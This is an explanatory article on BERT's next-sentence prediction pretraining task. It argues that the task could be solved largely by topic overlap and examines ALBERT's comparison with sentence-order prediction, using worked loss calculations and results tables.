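# Shortcut solutions in language-model pretraining: how next-sentence prediction could be solved by topic alone

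## What is next-sentence prediction, and why was BERT trained on it?

Next-sentence prediction (NSP) is a training task in which a language model reads two stretches of text and decides whether the second followed the first in the source or came from elsewhere in the collection. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made it one of the two tasks they used to train Google's language model BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers). They wanted the model to learn how sentences relate to one another. Later researchers argued that a model could solve most of the task more simply, by checking whether the two texts share a topic.

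BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word using its representations of the other words in the input. The smaller version has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the larger one has 340 million. When BERT appeared, it had the best published results on eleven language tasks.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and self-supervision

BERT's training has two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on a general task, called the pretraining objective, using a large body of unannotated text. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, and each pretraining run took four days. In fine-tuning, a developer adds one output layer to the pretrained network and trains the whole network on labelled examples of a particular job, called a downstream task, such as answering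 questions. Each downstream task gets its own copy of the network. Fine-tuning takes little compute. For any result in the paper, it took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a processor that Google rents out for machine learning.

Pretraining needs correct answers to learn from, but the 3.3 billion words of training text had not been labelled by hand. A self-supervised objective generates the answers automatically from the text. *An efficient framework for learning sentence representations* (Logeswaran and Lee, 2018) describes such objectives as using labels that are "freely available with the data".

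BERT's other pretraining objective is masked language modelling (MLM). The training program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each input, and the network has to predict them from the text on both sides. If the program picks the last word of "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a placeholder 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. It doesn't always use the placeholder because the placeholder never occurs in fine-tuning, so a network that had learned to work only with placeholders would be badly prepared for real text.

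### Building one NSP example

NSP labels come from the order of the text. The BERT paper calls the two halves of an input "sentences", but each is usually several sentences long, so "segment" is clearer. The data-preparation script released by Google AI Language (2018) builds each pair as follows.

1. It reads a document sentence by sentence and collects consecutive sentences until they roughly fill the input. The paper's limit is 512 tokens, though for the first 90% of training steps the inputs had only 128.
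2. It cuts this run of sentences at a random sentence boundary. Everything before the cut becomes segment A, for example "the man went to the store".
3. Half the time, segment B is the text that really came after the cut ("he bought a gallon of milk"), and the label is "is next". The other half of the time the script goes to another document, starts at a random sentence and takes B from there ("penguins are flightless birds"). The label is then "not next", and the pair is a negative example, one that the model should reject.
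4. It trims the pair to length and joins the segments into a single sequence. A classification marker, abbreviated CLS, stands at the front; a separator marker, abbreviated SEP, follows each segment.
5. It hides some of the words for MLM, so that both objectives use the same input.

The network then turns every token into a vector that combines the token's identity, its position and whether it belongs to A or B. The last layer outputs one vector per token. The vector at the classification marker, which Devlin and colleagues call *C*, goes to a small classifier that predicts whether B follows A. Both segments pass through the network together, so at every layer the words of A can influence the representations of the words of B, and vice versa. *C* can therefore reflect any match or mismatch between the two segments.

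The paper says only that a false B is a random sentence "from the corpus". If the script's random draw lands on the document it is already processing, it draws again, up to ten times. In a large corpus, this makes practically every negative example a pair from two different documents, which is how *On Losses for Modern Language Models* (Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, 2020) describes the task. According to *6.4. 使用 BERT 进行预训练*, a Chinese translation of Google's instructions, the original program behind the published model was in C++ and had some extra complications, but the released script does generate the data that the paper describes.

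The script's programmers split the text between sentences. They explained in a code comment that an arbitrary split point would make NSP "too easy", presumably because half a sentence gives away which other half belongs to it. Splitting between sentences removes that clue but leaves any clues from the topics of the two segments.

### The loss

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. The paper describes the NSP loss in words and prints no formula, but the standard one for a yes-or-no question is binary cross-entropy. Let *y* be 1 if B is the true next segment and 0 if it is not, and let *p* be the probability that the classifier assigns to "is next". In its simplest form the classifier computes *p* from a weighted sum of the entries of *C*, squeezed into the range between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is then

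$$L_{\text{NSP}} = -\big[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

A network that cannot distinguish true continuations from random segments and outputs *p* = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every pair (with natural logarithms). If it outputs 0.98, its loss is 0.02 when B is the true continuation and 3.9 when B is a random segment. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, and the network can lower its average loss by using any evidence that reliably separates the two kinds of pair.

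The MLM loss has the same form over a larger set of options: it is the average of −log *p* for the correct token at the chosen positions. BERT's training adds the two:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + L_{\text{NSP}}$$

A full 512-token input has about 77 tokens to predict but only one NSP label. The training program averages each loss before adding the two together, so the NSP label still matters. Neither loss depends on how the network arrives at its answer.

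### Why Devlin and colleagues added it

The BERT paper's stated reason for using next-sentence prediction is that many important downstream tasks depend on the relationship between two sentences, which language modelling does not capture directly. Its examples are question answering, where a system has to connect a question with a passage, and natural language inference, where it has to decide whether one statement follows from another. This reasoning is plausible. A model can fill the gap in "he bought a ____ of milk" largely from the neighbouring words, and may seldom need to work out how one whole passage bears on another. Next-sentence prediction requires the model to judge two passages together, and anyone with a collection of intact documents can produce as many examples as they need.

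Next-sentence prediction also matched the input format of many fine-tuning tasks. In those tasks, segments A and B are a question and a passage, or a premise and a hypothesis. BERT learned to use its separator and classification markers during pretraining, whereas OpenAI's GPT, the closest earlier model, was trained on its markers only in fine-tuning. This is an argument for pretraining on pairs, but it applies equally to other prediction tasks that use pairs.

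Devlin and colleagues called pretraining on NSP "very beneficial" to question answering and inference, based on a comparison (examined in a later section) with a model trained without it. They also reported in a footnote that the final model reached 97–98% accuracy on NSP. This accuracy on the pretraining task itself is called intrinsic accuracy. The footnote does not specify which pairs were used to measure it or describe the remaining errors. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had clearly learned to distinguish true pairs from false ones. We would expect such high accuracy if BERT had learned how passages follow from each other, but equally if the false pairs were easy to spot.

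Whether the training helped is a question for downstream tests. These are the ones that the research on NSP uses most:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) | Decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither |
| QNLI (Question Natural Language Inference) | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; the wrong sentences come from the same paragraph as the right ones |
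| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Decide whether one text follows from another, with only about 2,500 training examples |
| SQuAD 1.1 (Stanford Question Answering Dataset) | Mark the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, except that some questions have no answer in the passage |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice questions about a text, taken from English examinations for Chinese school pupils |
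| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative |
| GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) | A collection that includes MNLI, QNLI, RTE and SST-2; researchers often report the average score |

SST-2 is the only one of these tests whose input is a single sentence. If NSP teaches something specific about relations between passages, the benefit should appear in the other tests first.

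### Earlier objectives built on neighbouring sentences

The idea of learning from sentence order predates BERT. In *Skip-Thought Vectors*, Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015) trained a network to compress a sentence into a vector and then generate the sentences before and after it. Given "I could see the cat on the steps", it had to produce "I got back home" and "This was strange". They trained it on 11,038 novels, which took about two weeks, largely because the network had to generate the neighbouring sentences word by word.

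Two later groups trained models to choose among possible answers instead of writing sentences, which is much faster. Jernite, Bowman and Sontag (2017), in *Discourse-Based Objectives for Fast Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning*, trained sentence encoders for eight hours on three such tasks. In the first, the model predicted whether two adjacent sentences were in their original order. In the second, it was given the first three sentences of a paragraph and picked the fourth from five candidates. In the third, it predicted what type of conjunction (such as "however" or "therefore") the researchers had deleted from the start of a sentence. Logeswaran and Lee's method, Quick Thoughts, also picks the true neighbour of a sentence from a set of candidates. It trained in about 11 hours, against 336 for Skip-Thought by their count, and did as well or better on most of their tests.

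Devlin and colleagues acknowledged that both methods were closely related to NSP. The main difference they pointed to was that the earlier methods passed only sentence vectors to the downstream task, while BERT passes on the whole network. They did not discuss how the methods also differ in where their negative examples come from. Jernite and colleagues took the four wrong candidates from later in the same paragraph, so all five candidates were on the same subject. Their best model chose correctly 30.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and scored 58.3% on the switched pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These were small networks that encoded each sentence separately, so their scores are not directly comparable with BERT's. Still, the gap between 58% and BERT's 97% is large enough to raise the question of how much of it came from the model and how much from the choice of negative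 examples.

Logeswaran and Lee, however, found that the source of the wrong answers made little difference for their method. They drew their candidates from the same contiguous run of text as the true neighbour, which in a corpus of novels usually means the same book. This worked as well as using random sentences or sentences close in meaning to the input. But their model chose among hundreds of candidates, with 400 sentences in a batch, whereas a model trained on NSP sees one candidate and predicts whether it is the next sentence.

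### Topic cues, coherence and shortcuts

Three terms are needed to discuss what BERT may have learned from this task.

A topic cue is evidence that two segments are about the same thing, whatever their order or logical relation. For example, "ferry" and "harbour" appear in both "The ferry leaves the harbour at nine" and "The town rebuilt the harbour for its ferry in 1890", which is good evidence that the sentences share a topic. Swapping the sentences would not change the strength of that evidence.

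Coherence is the set of relations (of reference, order, cause and argument) that make one passage a sensible continuation of another. In "Anna missed the last ferry. She slept in the waiting room," the word "she" refers to Anna, and the missed ferry explains why she slept there. Swapping the sentences would put the pronoun before the name and the effect before its cause. Some coherent pairs read equally well in either order, such as Jernite and colleagues' example, "I saw flowers on the ground. I heard birds in the trees." They also observe that readers expect each sentence to be relevant to the topic under discussion, as well as interpretable in its context. Coherent text therefore normally contains topic cues too, such as the related terms "ferry" and "waiting room" in the pair about Anna.

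A shortcut is a rule that scores well on the training task without the skill the task was meant to require. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows in meadows but fails when the cow is somewhere unusual, because grass was a good enough predictor of "cow" in its training pictures. In another, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

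Suppose an NSP pair consists of "The bakery opens at six" followed by "Comets consist largely of ice and dust". A rule that accepts pairs only when their topics match correctly rejects this one without any grasp of reference, order or cause. The same rule would accept the two sentences about Anna in either order. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging. In their example, the training pictures did not show whether the network was meant to classify by shape or by position. Devlin and colleagues said they wanted a model that understands the relationships between sentences, but the only training signal for NSP was a label on each pair.

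## How can topic alone tell a true next passage from a random one?

A segment from another document is usually about a different topic than segment A, and it does not continue A's story or argument. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) pointed this out in a footnote in *ALBERT*, their paper on a smaller variant of BERT, calling the false segment "misaligned both from a topic and from a coherence perspective". They concluded that next-sentence prediction combines topic prediction and coherence prediction. A model that can do either one will usually get the label right.

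To separate the two cues, the training data would need pairs on a single topic in which B does not continue A. NSP training has hardly any:

| Pair | Same topic? | Does B continue A? | Share of NSP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and the text that came after it | Nearly always | Yes | Half |
| A and a segment from another document | Rarely | No | Half |
| A and a distant segment of the same document | Usually | No | Practically none |
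| A true pair with its segments swapped | Nearly always | Usually not | None |

### A word-overlap rule that gets the label right

Suppose segment A is "Marta's hive lost most of its bees in February. She found the queen alive and fed the colony sugar syrup." The true next segment is "By April the queen was laying again. The colony had filled two frames, and Marta stopped the syrup." The false one, from another document, is "The bridge carries two railway lines over the estuary. Engineers replaced its cables after the storm."

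A very simple program can tell them apart. It lists the content words of each segment, ignoring words such as "the", "its" and "was". It then divides the number of words that the two lists share by the number of different words in both lists together:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{|W_A \cap W_B|}{|W_A \cup W_B|}$$

Segment A has 12 content words and the true continuation has 10. They share four ("Marta", "queen", "colony" and "syrup"), so together they have 18 distinct words and the score is 4/18, or about 0.22. The bridge segment shares no content words with A and scores 0. A rule that labels a pair as a true continuation when its score is above 0.1 gets both pairs right.

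The rule ignores word order. Sorting the words in each segment alphabetically would not change the scores. Swapping the two segments also leaves the score at 0.22, although Marta then stops the syrup before the text has mentioned that she was feeding the bees. A careful reader who followed the story from February to April would also label the original pairs correctly. The reader and the word-counting program make the same decisions on these two pairs, so the NSP loss cannot distinguish between them.

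In real text, two passages on one subject may have no words in common, though a neural network can partly overcome this by learning that "hive" and "honey" tend to occur together. Sentences with hardly any topic are a harder problem. In *Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (2026), many of a topic model's classification errors involved generic remarks such as "I won't argue too much about anything". NSP segments are usually longer, which makes their topic clearer, but the random cut sometimes leaves a segment of one short sentence.

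### How much of the loss a topic check removes

The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how accurate a pure topic check would be on BERT's training pairs. Assume that it is right on 98% of the true pairs and 98% of the false ones. The best a classifier can do with this information alone is to output *p* = 0.98 when the topics match and *p* = 0.02 when they don't. Its average loss is then

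$$-0.98\ln 0.98 - 0.02\ln 0.02 \approx 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098$$

in nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms, compared with 0.693 for guessing. The topic check has therefore removed about 86% of the loss before the classifier has used any information about reference, order or cause. Everything that coherence could still contribute lies in the remaining 0.098. The result depends on the assumed accuracy: a check that is right 90% of the time leaves a loss of 0.325 and removes only 53%.

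If both segments always share a topic, comparing their topics gives the same result for true and false pairs. Using topic alone, the classifier can do no better than predict *p* = 0.5 for every pair, so its cross-entropy loss stays at 0.693.

A topic check also weakens the training signal. Let *z* be the weighted sum from which the classifier computes *p*. The derivative of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*, and its size determines how strongly each pair affects the network's parameters. At the start, *p* = 0.5, so the size is 0.5 for every pair. Once the 98% check is in place, the size is 0.02 for pairs the check gets right and 0.98 for pairs it gets wrong. The average is 0.039, about a thirteenth of the starting value, and half of it comes from the 2% of pairs on which topic misleads. Coherence could help with those pairs, so training still favors learning it, but less strongly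 than before.

### Why training tends to find the easier cue first

The loss calculation shows how well a topic check would perform, but not whether a network would learn one. Research on simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to find simple rules before complex ones, gives some reason to expect that it would.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the classes. Each image in one dataset stacks two pictures, a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so a network can classify by the digit, the vehicle or both. After training, the researchers shuffled the digits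 among the test images, and the networks' performance fell to chance. When they shuffled the vehicles instead, performance stayed the same, because the networks had ignored the vehicles.

The bias can persist even when the simple feature is less accurate. In one of Shah and colleagues' synthetic datasets, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while the complex features allowed 100%, yet the networks still relied on the simple feature alone. NSP is similar in that topic is a very good but imperfect guide. However, Shah and colleagues experimented on numbers and images, and only conjecture that their findings extend to other kinds of data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave the idea a firmer mathematical basis, but for networks much shallower than BERT.

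In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) found that a small BERT-like model learned simple patterns in text before complicated ones. They trained the model with MLM on Wikipedia articles and generated artificial versions of the text that preserved only the statistical interactions among groups of words up to a chosen size. For about the first 20 passes through the data, the model's loss was similar on all versions. After about 60 passes, the model had stopped improving on the versions limited to smaller groups but continued to improve on those that included larger ones.

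Matching "queen" in one segment with "queen" in another involves two words, while recognising that "stopped the syrup" presupposes an earlier feeding involves more words and depends on their order. By analogy, BERT should learn to match words first. But the same experiment also counts against a strong version of the shortcut argument, since the model later learned the harder patterns when they reduced its loss.

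*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) lists topic-level correlations among the easy features of language modelling. Learning one of these features lowers a model's loss even if the model has not learned the features that require reasoning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which compares transformers with simpler networks, cites a finding that transformers' simplicity bias can be extreme. The bias stopped transformers from learning from noisy examples on some specially constructed datasets of Boolean functions.

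*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how models change during training, raises the possibility that models are biased towards frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and may learn simple patterns first only because they are common in the data. For NSP, both explanations predict that a model would learn to detect topic mismatches first, because they are simple and present in nearly every false pair.

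More data can also change which rule a network prefers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule costs *L* bits to describe, plus *D* bits for every example, where *D* measures how much worse its predictions are than the best possible ones. With *N* examples, the total is *L* + *ND*. A more complex but more accurate rule becomes worthwhile when

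$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable clue to the label and shape was harder to learn but more reliable. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on shape. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

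Applying the formula roughly to BERT does not settle the question. A corpus of 3.3 billion words yields at least 26 million inputs of 128 tokens. In the 98% example, perfect use of coherence would save up to 0.098 nats, or 0.14 bits, per pair, for a total of about 3.6 million bits. Under this theory, a network should also learn coherence if the additional rule can be described in fewer bits than that. Nobody seems to have estimated how many bits the rule takes. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate features, but Marty and colleagues' networks blended the two clues around the switching point.

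### Masked words may already teach topic

Lan and colleagues also conjectured that next-sentence prediction helped so little because topic prediction overlaps more with what a model learns from masked language modeling than coherence prediction does.

MLM rewards a network for representing topic, whether or not the network also trains on NSP. In "By April the ____ was laying again", for example, both "queen" and "hen" fit the grammar, but a model that represents the text as being about bees will assign more probability to "queen". The NSP classifier then needs only to compare two topics that the network already represents, which makes the shortcut even easier to learn. It would also mean that the NSP loss adds little, because the network would have learned about topic anyway.

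False pairs may strengthen this effect. Segment A helps predict the hidden words of B only if the two belong together, so detecting a mismatch should help with MLM too.

But MLM can also teach coherence. To choose between "she" and "he" at the start of a sentence, a model may have to identify who the previous sentence was about. The conjecture requires only that topic help predict more of the hidden words than coherence does. That is plausible, since most sentences contain several words that depend on the topic and few that depend on the exact relation to the previous passage.

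### Other shallow cues

Topic is the broadest clue, but several others could help a classifier without much understanding of how the passages relate:

- A rare name that appears in both segments is strong evidence that they come from the same document, even if the classifier has no idea what the person did.
- A false pair can join dialogue from a novel to an encyclopedia entry, and the difference in style gives it away.
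- A true B never opens a document, because A comes before it. A random B can start at any sentence, including the first. "Penguins are flightless birds" looks like the first line of an article, so a classifier could reject it without reading A.
- The second segment may begin with a conjunction such as "however" or "therefore".

In *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) argued that topic can give away the answer in next-sentence prediction, as Lan and colleagues did the same month, and proposed a three-way task in response. They noted that an opening conjunction or shared words can make a true pair obvious. The conjunction is probably a weak clue by itself, since a random second passage can open with "however" almost as often as a true one. To use it, a classifier would have to check whether the contrast makes sense after the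 first passage, which is already a judgement about coherence.

Another example is "X is beautiful" followed by "Y loves X". A model could judge the pair consecutive because "beautiful" and "loves" often occur near each other, without encoding who loves whom. This is still word association, but it works even when the segments share no words.

### A missing baseline

The most direct test of the topic argument would be to train a classifier that ignores word order, such as a word-overlap or bag-of-words model, on BERT's NSP pairs and report its accuracy. Nobody seems to have published such a result. A score near 97% would show that the task requires almost no information beyond which words occur, while a score near 75% would show that BERT must have used more.

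Later papers nevertheless state the conclusion with some confidence. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz write that NSP is "often solvable through lexical overlap", citing Xu and colleagues, who argue the point from how the pairs are built. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023), a study of BERT models trained on the British National Corpus, takes the argument from Lan and colleagues. Because these papers share a few original arguments and experiments, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

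The closest available measurement predates BERT and comes from *Contextual LSTM (CLSTM) models for Large scale NLP tasks* (2016). A recurrent network read three sentences and chose the fourth from 50 candidates, so guessing would succeed 2% of the time. It chose correctly 52% of the time from the words alone, and 63% when it also had each sentence's topic. Topic information therefore helped the network recognise the next sentence, but the experiment did not test a model given only topics.

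The researchers then took all 50 candidates from the same topic. The task became harder, as the topic argument predicts. But the additional context improved the network's choices even more than it had with random candidates, which fits that argument less well. Sentences on the same broad topic may still have finer differences of subject that a model can use.

### Could be solved by topic, or was solved by topic?

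An easy task does not reveal how a particular network solved it. Let *t* be the topic evidence in a pair and *c* the coherence evidence. Since true and false pairs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the ideal classifier's log-odds as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{next}\mid t,c)}{P(\text{not next}\mid t,c)} = \log\frac{P(t\mid \text{next})}{P(t\mid \text{not next})} + \log\frac{P(c\mid t,\text{next})}{P(c\mid t,\text{not next})}$$

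The first term on the right is the contribution of topic. In the 98% example, a topic match contributes log 49, or about 3.9, and weak evidence of incoherence can't easily outweigh that. If the topic is unclear, the first term is close to zero and the prediction depends almost entirely on coherence. The classifier with the lowest possible loss therefore uses coherence wherever it adds information.

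A topic check sometimes gives the wrong answer. Two random documents may both be about football, so the check would wrongly accept one as the continuation of the other. It may also wrongly reject a true continuation that begins a new section or moves to a different scene in a novel.

The high accuracy that Devlin and colleagues reported could come from checking topic alone or from using both topic and coherence. Xia, Wu and Van Durme (2020), in *Which *BERT?*, a survey of BERT and its successors, go further, writing that later work suggested the model "simply learned topic". The construction of the task is not enough to support that claim, which needs a test where topic and coherence give different answers, as Shah and colleagues did with digits and vehicles.

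### Changing the source of the false segments

The easiest way to make topic less useful is to take some or all of the false segments from the same document as A. The table continues the illustrative calculation, assuming that a topic check finds a match for 98% of pairs from the same document and 2% of pairs from different documents.

| Source of the false segments | Loss left by the topic check | Share of the loss removed |
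|---|---|---|
| Other documents only | 0.098 | 86% |
| Half other documents, half the same document | 0.516 | 26% |
| The same document only | 0.693 | None |

The last row would somewhat understate how well topic alone can identify the true next passage. Long documents move from one subject to another, so A probably shares more words with the next paragraph than with one twenty pages later. Taking the false segments from the same paragraph, as Jernite and colleagues did, limits this difference.

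Topic would be a weaker cue in a corpus on a single subject. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) describes a model trained with MLM and NSP on hospital notes. Words such as "patient" could appear in any note, so they would do little to distinguish a true pair from a false one. But a note about pneumonia still differs from a note about a broken hip, and a classifier could learn to compare diagnoses instead of broad subjects. Comparing topics this way would require more specialised vocabulary and might lead to more mistakes, but it would still work to some extent.

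Swapping the two segments of a true pair removes the topic cue. Both orders contain the same words, and the overlap score is the same for each, *s*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*B*, *A*). If the two orders are equally common and have opposite labels, no rule that ignores order can do better than 50% accuracy or a loss of 0.693. Lan and colleagues used pairs of this kind to test a model trained on NSP.

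## What did the ALBERT comparison of NSP and SOP show?

Lan and colleagues trained the same small network three times: once on masked words alone, once on masked words and next-sentence prediction (NSP), and once on masked words and a new task, sentence-order prediction (SOP). They scored all three networks on both sentence tasks. The network trained on NSP got 90.5% of NSP pairs right but only 52.0% of SOP pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They concluded that NSP "ends up modeling only topic shift". The scores suggest that this network's classifier accepted most pairs that were in the wrong order. The scores are weaker evidence about what the rest of the network had learned, and the paper omits several details needed to judge this.

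### How SOP builds its examples

In sentence-order prediction, a model reads two consecutive segments of one document and decides whether they are in their original order or swapped. Only the negative examples differ from those in NSP. With the two passages about Marta's bees, the positive example puts the February passage before the April one, and the negative example reverses them.

Google Research's *create_pretraining_data_google.py* (2019), a released script for preparing ALBERT's training data, builds pairs for either NSP or SOP, depending on one setting. For SOP, it cuts a run of consecutive sentences in two, as BERT's script does, and swaps the two parts half the time. It labels swapped pairs 1 and unswapped pairs 0.

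The script makes an exception when the run contains only one sentence. With nothing to swap, it takes the second segment from another document, as in NSP, and labels the pair as swapped. A run can be this short at the end of a document or when the script's target length is very short. For one document in ten, the script picks a random target length between 2 and 509 tokens. Few of these targets are shorter than a sentence, but a document with such a target produces one example per sentence, while a normal document produces one for every 20 or so sentences. If every sentence had 25 tokens, about 8% of the examples in the SOP data would be pairs from different documents.

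Nobody has reported whether the published experiment's data had the same exception. A comment in the script mentions "original data" created by Lan, so the released program may not be the one that produced that data. A later TensorFlow function for building ALBERT's SOP task, *tfm.nlp.ops.get_sentence_order_labels*, differs again, with a setting for how often it picks a random sentence instead of the one that follows. Two models described as trained on SOP may therefore have seen different kinds of negative example.

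### The three networks and the test data

The experiment used ALBERT-base, the smallest ALBERT model. It has 12 layers, like BERT-base, but all 12 share the same parameters. It stores each vocabulary item as a vector of 128 numbers and expands this to 768 inside the network. These changes reduce the parameter count to 12 million, about a ninth of BERT-base's.

Lan and colleagues trained on the same books and Wikipedia text as BERT, about 16 gigabytes. Their standard run had 125,000 steps of 4,096 inputs each, or 512 million inputs, so training covered the corpus many times. Their version of MLM hides runs of one, two or three words, with probabilities inversely proportional to length (about 55%, 27% and 18%).

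The intrinsic scores come from a development set (text held out from training) built from the development sets of SQuAD and RACE. It was used only to monitor training, not to select models. It contains Wikipedia paragraphs and English examination texts, so part of it is unlike the pretraining corpus. This may be one reason why the NSP score is 90.5%, well below the 97–98% that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT. Another may be that the network is much smaller. SQuAD also takes several paragraphs from each Wikipedia article. If the development set treated each paragraph as a document, some of its false pairs came from the same article, and a topic check would wrongly accept many of them.

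The full results are below, in percentages. The two SQuAD scores are exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps the correct one.

| Test | No sentence task | NSP | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLM accuracy | 54.9 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| NSP accuracy | 52.4 | 90.5 | 78.9 |
| SOP accuracy | 53.3 | 52.0 | 86.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.6 / 81.5 | 88.4 / 81.5 | 89.3 / 82.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.1 / 75.3 | 77.2 / 74.6 | 80.0 / 77.1 |
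| MNLI | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| SST-2 | 89.9 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| RACE | 61.7 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Downstream average | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.1 |

### How the networks were probably scored

Lan and colleagues do not report how they scored the NSP network on SOP. They could have treated its answer "not next" as "swapped" and used the classifier as it was, trained a new classifier on SOP pairs while keeping the network fixed, or retrained the whole network. The second author's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (Chen, 2022), reprints the results and the conclusion without adding this detail.

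The ALBERT researchers probably used the existing classifier without retraining it. In the released code, both tasks store their answer as a single yes-or-no label named "next_sentence_labels", and Google AI's *run_pretraining_test.py* (2018) builds its test records with only that label. A model trained on one task can therefore run on the other task's data unchanged. The scores also fit this reading, since the network trained without a sentence task got 52.4% on NSP, and retraining it on NSP pairs would surely have raised that figure much further.

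If so, the first column is weak evidence of what a network learns from masked words, because that network's sentence classifier would never have been trained and its 52.4% and 53.3% would come from arbitrary weights. Lan and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that the NSP network's 52.0% is similar to the "random-guess performance" of this network. This network's score is a fair measure of chance, but the comparison does not show that the two networks have learned equally little about order.

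### What the NSP network did with swapped pairs

Suppose that they did use the existing classifier, that each test had equal numbers of true and false pairs, and that the true pairs were the same in both. Let *a* be the share of true pairs that the NSP network accepts, *b* the share of swapped pairs that it accepts, and *r* the share of pairs from different documents that it rejects. The two scores are then

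$$\frac{a + r}{2} = 0.905 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a + (1-b)}{2} = 0.520$$

Since *r* cannot be more than 1, the first equation requires *a* to be at least 0.81. The second gives *b* = *a* − 0.04, so the network must have accepted at least 77% of the swapped pairs, almost as often as it accepted pairs in the right order. This is a poor result for NSP as a way to train a detector of incoherent text.

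Even the difference of four percentage points may be unrelated to order. If the development set contained the released script's exception, a classifier that accepts every same-document pair and rejects every cross-document pair would score above 50% on SOP, and exactly 52.0% with 4% of such exceptions. Sampling error could also explain the difference. The paper does not give the number of test pairs, but with 1,000 of them, the standard error of a score near 50% would be 1.6 points.

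### Why a rule that ignores order scores 50%

A rule that ignores order, such as the word-overlap rule for Marta's bees, gives the same answer for (*A*, *B*) as for (*B*, *A*). Let *q* be the share of passages for which such a rule answers "original order". When the segments are in their original order, it is right with probability *q*. When they are swapped it gives the same answers as before, so it is right with probability 1 − *q*. Both cases are equally common, and the expected accuracy is

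$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This holds for every value of *q*, regardless of the rule's accuracy on NSP. The network trained on NSP scored about 50% on SOP, as would a network that had learned only to compare topics.

The same would be true of a network that relied on other clues that swapping doesn't change, such as rare names or style. A network might also recognise that two passages describe one scene, as in Jernite and colleagues' example of the flowers and birds. It would have learned something about coherence but would still accept both orders. "Only topic shift" is therefore more specific than the evidence supports. Separating topic from the rest of coherence would also have required false pairs from distant parts of the same document, which neither test was designed to include.

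### Why a score of 50% does not prove that a network ignores order

The converse of the argument fails. A classifier turns its probability into an answer by comparing it with a cutoff, normally 0.5, and the accuracy score records only which side of the cutoff each pair falls on. Here are three invented classifiers and the probability of "is next" that each gives to a typical passage in the two orders:

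| Classifier | Original order | Swapped | SOP accuracy with a cutoff of 0.5 | Accuracy at picking the original from the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores order | 0.98 | 0.98 | 50% | 50% |
| Slightly prefers the original order | 0.99 | 0.95 | 50% | 100% |
| Rejects swapped passages | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

The second classifier always gives the original order a higher probability, but it accepts both orders and gets the same SOP accuracy as the first. The published scores cannot distinguish between the two. One could tell them apart without further training by running the NSP network on each passage in both orders and counting how often the original gets the higher probability, but Lan and colleagues report no such comparison.

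A network trained on NSP can be expected to accept both orders, even if it detects the difference, because swapped pairs do not occur in NSP training, either as positive or as negative examples. The network learns to separate continuations from segments from other documents. A swapped pair shares its topic, names and style with a true continuation, so the network is likely to accept it by a wide margin. In the illustrative 98% example, signs of the wrong order would have to outweigh a topic match worth odds of 49 to 1, and nothing in NSP training links those signs to the label "not next".

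The network can also encode information that does not affect the classifier's output. Suppose one entry of *C*, the vector that the classifier takes as input, recorded perfectly whether the segments were in order. Training on NSP would do little to give that entry any weight. Without using it, the classifier would score 50% on SOP, while a new classifier trained to use it would score 100%. Information about order might also be in the vectors of individual words, which the NSP classifier does not use directly. Researchers can look for it by training a small new classifier on the network's representations, a method called probing.

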